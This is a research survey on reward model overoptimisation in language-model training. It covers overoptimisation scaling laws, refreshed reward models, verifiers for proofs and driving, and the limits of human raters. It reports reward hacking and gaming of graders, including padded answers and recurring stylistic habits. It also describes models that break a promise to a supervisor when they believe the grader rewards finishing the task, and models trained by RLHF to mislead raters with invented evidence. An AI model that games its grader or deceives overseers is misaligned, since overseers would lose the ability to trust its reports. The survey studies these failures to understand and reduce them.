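True quality usually rises at first and then falls, while the reward model's score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation. The peak in true quality is the most that training against that reward model can achieve, and a developer who watches only the score will train past it. Retraining the reward model as the generator changes can raise the peak, but the gains tend to shrink with each round, and the generator often learns to exploit new errors in the reward model.

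### Why the errors get worse during training

Rad and colleagues' theory of random errors assumes that a verifier's error rates stay the same. A reward model's error rates generally change as the generator trains, because the reward model learned to score from a sample of outputs that usually predates that training. Training makes high-scoring outputs more common, whether they are good or just overrated. For example, if longer answers were nearly always better in the original sample, the reward model may reward length well past the point where it helps.

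*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows the effect without any training, using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A language model wrote many answers, and a small reward model picked the one it scored highest. It picked "A sponge" from 10 answers, with a score of 0.23, and an answer about a tornado from 100, with a score of 0.90. The larger set gave the reward model more chances to score a wrong answer highly.

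The formula in the previous section, where quality is ρ times the score plus independent noise, cannot produce a decline in quality, because a higher score always means higher expected quality. For quality to fall, this must stop being true among the highest-scoring outputs. Gao and colleagues think this happens mainly because training moves the generator's answers away from those the reward model learned from.

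*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared exploitable verifier errors with random ones on a task where a program can calculate the true score exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model had to name the features of a request that determined whether an access-control policy allowed or blocked it, and lost marks for naming irrelevant ones. One faulty verifier checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, so it did not deduct marks for irrelevant features.

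The model responded by listing more features. One late explanation named eight when only three mattered. After 150 training steps, the faulty verifier's score was 0.94, but the true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with the exact verifier raised the true score to 0.87. Random errors weakened the training signal but did not lead the model to pad its answers. Among verifiers that ranked a worse explanation above a better one equally often, those that overrated explanations did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them. Overrating was also more harmful in replications, but how much more is uncertain.

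### A law for the rise and fall

To measure overoptimisation properly, researchers need to know the true quality of many answers, and human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons, and then trained a generator with 1.2 billion parameters against each small reward model. The gold reward model scored the generator's answers throughout, but these scores did not affect the training.

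Gao and colleagues measured how far training had moved the generator by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average logarithm of how many times more probable the trained generator's answers are than they were under the original generator. It is zero before training and grows as the generator changes. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the change in the gold score closely followed this curve:

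R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much the reward model's guidance helps, and β reflects how quickly its errors take over. The slope of the curve is α − β − β log d. It is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at:

d* = e^(α/β − 1)

At that distance, α − β log d equals β, so the highest gold score is βd*. The score falls back to its starting value when log d = α/β, at about 2.7 times the peak's distance from the original model.

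Suppose α is 0.6 and β is 0.2. The gold score then peaks at d = 7.4 (a KL divergence of about 55), 1.5 standard deviations above its starting value. By d = 20 the gain is gone, and further training makes the generator worse than it was originally.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, while α hardly changed. If β fell from 0.2 to 0.15 in the example, the peak would double to 3.0. A better outside verifier therefore raises the limit, and a modest drop in β can raise it a lot. More comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000, the reward models were barely better than guessing. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved the gold score, but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

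The size of the generator mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter generator started from a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A penalty for drifting from the original model made training stop earlier on the same curve without raising the peak gold score, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

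The law was fitted to data, not derived from a theory of learning. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it must be wrong for very small changes. A related curve for picking the best of n answers passed a stricter test. Gao and colleagues chose its form using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

The gold reward model is not a perfect standard. For the riddle, it scored an answer about a pothole at 0.55 and "A sponge" at only 0.48. The experiment measures how a small reward model differs from the source of its labels, and any errors in human labels would add to that difference.

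### What a refreshed reward model should gain

A natural remedy is to pause training, collect comparisons of the generator's latest answers and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues used their law to predict the benefit. They assumed that α and β are the same for every new reward model, and that the distances from successive rounds add up. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each round gains:

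(d/k)(α − β log(d/k))

Multiplying by k and using log(d/k) = log d − log k gives the total:

R(d, k) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The refreshed reward models add βd log k to the score at the same total distance d. They also make further training worthwhile, because each round can go as far as the old peak, d*, and gain βd* before more training would lower the score. After k rounds, the generator has moved k times as far and gained k times as much. The table continues the example with α = 0.6 and β = 0.2.

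| Reward models used | Gold score at d = 7.4 | Gold score at the new peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 5.9 |
| 8 | 4.6 | 11.8 |

Neither column can keep growing. In the first, the total distance is fixed, so adding rounds makes each one shorter, until each is so short that it falls in the region near zero where the law doesn't hold. Gao and colleagues expect the prediction to fail beyond some number of rounds for this reason, but they don't know the number. In the second column, an answer can only be improved so much, so the gain per round has to shrink as the generator gets better, and α and β cannot stay constant.

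Even where the prediction holds, refreshing does not change α. If the reward model's labels contain ordinary noise, training against it will still produce less improvement than its scores indicate.

### Four rounds in practice

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran this process for four rounds. The generator had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 million or 160 million, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. In each round, the generator answered 1,000 instructions twice, the gold reward model picked the better answer in each pair, and a new reward model learned from those choices. The generator then trained against the new reward model for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every version with eight random seeds.

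In the first round, the gold score rose and then collapsed, dropping below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergences in the versions that restarted the generator from the base model each round. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score also narrowed. But the improvement shrank with each round, most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained in every version.

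Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Part of this advantage comes from having more data, since the pooled set was four times as large by the last round. But reward models trained only on the newest comparisons also did much better than those in the first round, so fresh data helps even when the amount stays the same. The first reward model may have been unusually easy to exploit, because it was trained on fewer comparisons than Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance.

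The starting point for each round made a large difference:

- Restarting from the base model was the most reliable choice. It discards any bad habits from the previous round, but also any progress, so all the improvement has to come from the better reward model.
- Continuing from the previous round's generator was the worst. The average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth round.
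- Starting from a blend of the previous round's starting model and its trained version gave steady improvement, but did not catch up with restarting. It also failed to rescue the runs that had overoptimised most.

These results don't support the prediction that the peak grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but they don't test it cleanly. The prediction requires distances to add up across rounds, and they don't when the generator restarts from the base model. Distances can add up when the generator continues from the previous round, but 6,000 steps took the early rounds well past their peaks, so the next round began with a damaged generator that also produced less varied answers. A fairer test would stop each round near its peak and continue from there.

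When the reward models were small, combining those from different rounds worked less well than pooling the data from those rounds. With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging their scores or taking the lowest score worked almost as well as pooling the data by the fourth round. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models are harder to overoptimise.

### Updating the reward model during training

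Several recent methods update the reward model while the generator trains. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that this can raise the limit. Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research. A stronger Claude model stood in for a human expert, and a copy of the generator served as the reward model.

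Training directly on the expert's scores raised the expert's rating by 39 points out of 100 for the stories and 18 for the plans. Ye and Benton treated these gains as the maximum and measured what share of them each cheaper method achieved.

| Source of the reward | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the generator, with no updates | 8% | 39% |
| The copy, with a marking guide rewritten during training | Up to 35% | About 35% |
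| The copy, fine-tuned on fresh expert gradings | About 80% to 100% | 100% |

Rewriting the marking guide helped little after the first revision. Fine-tuning on fresh gradings worked far better, and for the stories it still needed only a third to a twentieth as many expert gradings as direct training. But these reward models had also learned from thousands of expert gradings before training began, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the later updates.

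Updating the reward model was not enough on its own to prevent overoptimisation. Ye and Benton trained one reward model to predict the expert's numerical scores without the written reasoning. It received as many gradings as the most successful version, and each update brought it back into agreement with the expert, but the generator still overoptimised against it within 200 steps every time. In general, agreement between the reward model and the expert fell as training went on, as one would expect if the generator was moving toward answers that the reward model misjudged. Like Wolf and colleagues, Ye and Benton found overoptimisation hard to reverse.

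The maximum in this experiment came from training on the expert's own scores until the outputs became too repetitive. A refreshed reward model can close the gap to the expert, but nothing here suggests that it can go beyond what the expert can judge. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) left the reward model unchanged and added corrections to its score. Every five steps, a large language model checked a sample of the generator's responses for recurring flaws that the reward model seemed to encourage. It then wrote a penalty for one of them, and a second model applied all the current penalties to every response. The table shows how the generator, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, scored on outside benchmarks for mental health counselling and creative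 writing.

| Reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, after 200 steps | Stories, best | Stories, after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties both raised the peak and reduced the later decline. Without them, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

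Baldo and colleagues then tested whether a single retraining could fix the reward model. They added about 15,000 comparisons showing the habits they had found in counselling to the original 30,000, retrained the reward model, and trained a new generator against it. The benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the bad habits that appeared were new. On a standard test set, the original reward model was right 78.5% of the time and the retrained one 78.6%. Accuracy on ordinary responses is evidently a poor guide to how well a reward model will work in training.

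Updating a reward model continuously can cause problems. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated a reward model after every 64 comparisons, using a larger reward model in place of people. Earlier algorithms of this kind collapsed after a while, even though their reward models were kept up to date. Adding a small positive constant to every training signal prevented this. The best method, which also chose the most informative pairs to compare, needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the result of a fixed reward model trained on 200,000. This doesn't show that the method would reach a higher final level with unlimited labels.

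*CoRe* (2026) applies the same idea to video generation, retraining the reward model on the generator's current output. It argues that a fixed reward model receives no corrections for the unusual videos that training produces. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, agrees that such updates reduce the mismatch, but warns that the generator and reward model can settle into a form of exploitation that is harder to detect.

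### Models that learn what the grader wants

In all these experiments, a generator could learn to exploit a reward model by trial and error, without knowing it existed. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their law might not hold for models that could. More capable models sometimes reason about how their work will be graded. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

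A model that serves the grader is hard to detect from ordinary behaviour, because it acts just like one that serves the users when the grader rewards what users want. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented articles and memos in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and swapped the preferences for the second copy. If each copy writes in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is serving the grader.

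They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often than earlier ones did. When the documents set users against developers without mentioning the grader, the results changed much less over the run, so the models had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

A second test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it could not finish the task without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the share of cases in which the model broke its promise:

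| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, but far less honest when it believed the opposite. A developer whose grader rewarded honesty might therefore see improvement during training even if the model had not become reliably honest.

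Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Researchers at Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to exploit its tests. In the coding-style experiment, the two copies of this version differed by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

If a generator can infer what a reward model overrates, it may not need to find those errors by trial and error, and overoptimisation could set in sooner. Refreshing the reward model would change which outputs score well, but would not stop such a generator from optimising for the grader's score. Højmark and colleagues similarly argue that training against bad behaviour may only teach a reward-seeking model what the grader now rewards. They did not measure whether reward-seeking lowers a model's final quality, and they tested mostly coding tasks.

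## What can human labels add, and when do the raters become the limit?

Human labels can raise the limit on iterative training if people notice errors that the model's own checks miss. They add little once raters can no longer tell the model's good outputs from its bad ones. This can happen because the work is too hard to judge in the time available, or because training has made wrong answers more convincing.

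### Three ways to use human judgment

People can judge every output during training, label a sample to train a reward model, or correct an automatic verifier where it seems unreliable. Judging every output is rarely practical. In *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a driving model on about 1.4 million of its own outputs. At three minutes per output, one person would need about 69,000 hours, or some 35 years of full-time work, to judge them all. An automatic judge scored them instead, and people helped to calibrate it on 612 cases.

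| Use of human labels | Outside information | Labour |
|---|---|---|
| Judging every output | Fresh judgments of whatever the generator now produces | Grows with the length of training |
| Training a reward model | A fixed sample of judgments, usually older than most of the training | Often tens of thousands of comparisons, made once |
| Correcting a verifier | A few judgments, aimed at its current mistakes | Hundreds of cases, plus the work of finding them |

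A reward model can apply a limited number of human judgments to any number of outputs, but its errors grow as the generator changes. Each label is more useful when people label the outputs a verifier is unsure about, but this misses the cases where the verifier is confident and wrong.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

An answer key cannot check a proof, and Lean cannot check one written in ordinary language until someone formalizes it. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead used scores from mathematical experts to train a model that grades proofs, then used that grader to train a model that writes them.

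They collected 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs and had an existing DeepSeek model write and revise solutions. Experts scored a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The verifier then learned, by reinforcement learning, to criticize a proof and predict the expert's score:

reward = 1 − |predicted score − expert score|

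This reward has a loophole, because a verifier that gives a bad proof 0 earns full reward even if the flaw it describes does not exist. To close it, Shao and colleagues had experts score a sample of the verifier's criticisms and trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to predict those scores. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality score the meta-verifier gave the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier marked proofs as accurately as before. The rise doesn't show how far experts would have agreed with the meta-verifier's scores.

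Next, the generator trained against the verifier's scores. When it had to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call its own proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore made honest self-assessment part of the reward:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − verifier's score|) × quality of the self-criticism

If the verifier gives a proof 0, the generator earns nothing when it rates the proof as fully correct, but up to 0.24 when it identifies the proof as wrong and explains why. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so the generator does best by finding and fixing its mistakes before it answers.

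As the generator improved, the verifier needed practice on harder proofs. At first, experts labelled these with the help of the verifier's criticisms. In the last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure replaced the experts entirely:

1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks several times whether each reported flaw is real, and the majority decides.
3. If enough of the harshest analyses survive this check, the proof gets their score. If no reported flaw survives, it gets 1. The procedure drops unclear cases.

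Repeated analysis helps because a verifier that usually misses a flaw may sometimes catch it. If each analysis has an independent 10% chance of finding a particular flaw, 16 analyses have an 81% chance of finding it at least once, and 64 have a 99.9% chance. Training on the resulting labels teaches the verifier to find such flaws in a single analysis.

Experts graded the final model's proofs. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, and four problems and part of a fifth at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition it scored 118 out of 120, when the best human score was 90. These results also depended on a lot of search. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues report no comparison run without expert labels, so we can't tell from the scores how much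 the experts raised the limit.

### Is the loop still external once people have left it?

The last two rounds of training used no new human judgments. Each round's generator also started as a copy of the verifier, and from the second round on, the verifier started from a model that had learned both to generate and to verify. Taken alone, the last two rounds look like self-verification with a lot of compute.

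But the verifier had still learned from the experts' scores, so the loop started from external information even though nobody outside was correcting it any longer. Extra computing can help catch a flaw that the verifier sometimes recognizes, but not one that it never recognizes. A proof with such an unrecognized flaw gets a 1, and the next verifier learns to accept it. In Yi and colleagues' theorem, training eventually settles on this kind of repeated mistake.

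Some evidence suggests that such flaws were rare. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment in spot checks. In the competitions, the proofs that solved a problem had passed all 64 analyses, and when the model failed, it usually identified real flaws in its own proof. But this evidence covers only 24 problems and two rounds without human labeling. A longer run would give undetected flaws more time to build up.

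### Calling people back when the verifier stalls

In their driving experiment, Zhou and colleagues brought people back only when progress stalled. Their system, VeriFine, trains a model to describe a traffic scene and plan what to do next. Claude Opus 5 uses a written marking guide to answer five yes-or-no questions about an output, such as whether the action is safe and whether the reasoning covers everything that matters in the scene. A small model that imitates these answers gives the reward during training.

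Every 150 steps, the system also scores the driving model with a fixed evaluator, which compares the model's reasoning with expert-checked references. If this score stops rising, or no longer moves with the judge's score, people review cases where the judge is uncertain or inconsistent. An AI agent revises the marking guide to fit the human scores, and then the agent and the reviewers work through their remaining disagreements. The reviewers may also change their own scores.

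The first judge's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with human scores on ordinary scenes, but only 0.07 on difficult scenes that the improved driving model had attempted. The judge had become almost useless on the scenes where the model still needed to improve. After calibration, the correlation on difficult scenes rose to 0.74.

The next table gives the driving models' reasoning scores out of 100. All of them started from the same original model, which scored 60.6, and trained for the same number of steps.

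| Judge that gave the reward | Random training scenes | Scenes selected with the judge's help |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 58.7 | 67.3 |
| Second version | 65.3 | 70.6 |
| Third version | 68.5 | 71.6 |

The column for random scenes is more informative because only the judge changed between rows. Training against the first version of the judge left the model slightly worse than before, and the two revisions added almost 10 points. This is good evidence that correcting a verifier lets the same amount of training achieve more, although the runs had a fixed length and may not have reached their final level.

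The human work went beyond the 612 cases, because experts also checked the 2,134 scenes that the system used to detect a stall. Without those scenes, the system could not have determined when it needed help. The same approach raised a robot navigation model's score from 68.1 to 77.6.

### Persuasive wrong answers

Calibration assumes that people can spot errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes errors harder to spot. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Paid raters judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which version had produced them.

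| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more outputs after training, but accuracy hardly improved. The trained reading model made more consistent arguments and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with errors that a rater's three to five tests often missed.

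Time pressure was part of the problem. Raters had three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which take most people about 15 minutes to read, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. But they did not become more careless, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540) and still made more mistakes.

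Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in this experiment. The reward models for the reading task never received the passage. The generator received passages cut so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and in their rerun it learned to give the same letter almost every time. When they supplied the full text and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared.

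A reward model that is not given the passage has no information about which answer is right, so it can reward only how an argument sounds. Chandna and colleagues reran just one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The raters in the original study did accept more wrong answers after the model was trained, but it remains unclear how often a properly built RLHF system would produce such answers. Wen and colleagues also found that a model trained on true correctness became more accurate and misled raters far less often, which suggests the faulty reward was the cause.

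### Raters with AI assistants

An AI assistant can give raters evidence they don't have time to find themselves. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked AI outputs with different kinds of help. On cases where the model was least confident, unassisted people were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 60% for the model. This supports sending a verifier's uncertain cases to people.

On those cases, raters who saw the model's verdict, evidence and reasoning did well when the model was right, but did worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Showing raters two opposing arguments, as in a debate, seemed to reduce this over-reliance on the model.

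An assistant can also make raters agree without making them more accurate. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a very small trial in which four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. If the critique had missed a serious flaw, all four might have missed it too. A training system that treated their ratings as independent would then overestimate how reliable the result is.

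### A task where people still add information

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals, a judgment that has no answer key, in *TASTE*. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four scoring each one. Before any discussion, their preferences agreed only 53% of the time.

Rater agreement of 53% is close to a coin toss, but with enough raters, labels of that quality could still identify the better proposal. If one proposal is better and two raters each pick it independently with probability a, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 53% then corresponds to each rater being right about 62% of the time.

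The formula treats every disagreement as someone's error, but many were not errors. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions and attributed 17% of disagreements to a researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to someone not knowing earlier work. More careful reading would not settle the 23% that came from different expectations about what would work, or the 21% that came from different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality.

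Researchers then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Overall agreement did not improve (it was 49% afterwards), but it reached 68% for judgments that a researcher called strongly confident. Keeping only pairs with a clear difference in score, and limiting how often any proposal appeared, left 92 pairs with an estimated human accuracy of 77%. The scoring and discussion took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or roughly an hour for each pair kept.

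The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice on 60% of the pairs. The others scored as low as 41%, and none scored more than slightly above chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although they are among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

Some of the gap may be easy to close. Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs of proposals that addressed different research questions. On pairs written for the same question, models gave too much weight to how directly each proposal answered it, against the marking guide's instructions. The researchers had also discussed their scores with a colleague, which the models could not do.

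The benchmark measures agreement with experts, not whether the research would succeed, so a model with better judgment than the experts would also lose marks. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gives some reason to trust the experts. Reviewers expected the least success from AI proposals that resembled nothing human researchers had done, so the models seemed to be missing good ideas rather than just preferring different ones. Individual verdicts were less reliable. One published human paper scored 25 overall and was taken for AI work, while one AI proposal scored 75 and was taken for human work.

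### When the model is better than the rater

Models can already outperform people on some tasks with a measurable result. AI agents at Anthropic looked for ways to reduce ten alignment failures in language models, and their best method against deception beat ideas from experienced researchers. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four experts correctly identified 79% of AI-written research proposals and 72% of human-written ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 each identified all 32 proposals correctly. A developer would have no reason to train on raters' opinions for these tasks, because a benchmark or a record of who wrote each proposal gives a better answer.

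The difficult case is a model that surpasses its raters on a task where nobody can measure the result. Weak-to-strong experiments imitate this by using a weaker model as the supervisor instead of a person. Goel and colleagues trained student models on labels from smaller models. The students closed almost half of the gap between their supervisors' accuracy and the accuracy achieved with correct labels, so a rater's accuracy is not a strict ceiling. But the students began below their supervisors, which leaves open whether such labels would help a model that is already ahead.

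Raters can usefully judge a generator's answers even when they are less accurate than the generator. Suppose a generator is right 90% of the time, and raters accept 80% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. The raters are right only 80% of the time, yet 97% of the answers they accept are correct. If the generator learned to make its mistakes more convincing, and raters came to accept 65% of wrong answers, as they did in one of Wen and colleagues' reading tests, the share of accepted answers that are correct would drop to 92%. If raters accepted wrong answers as often as correct ones, their labels would add nothing.
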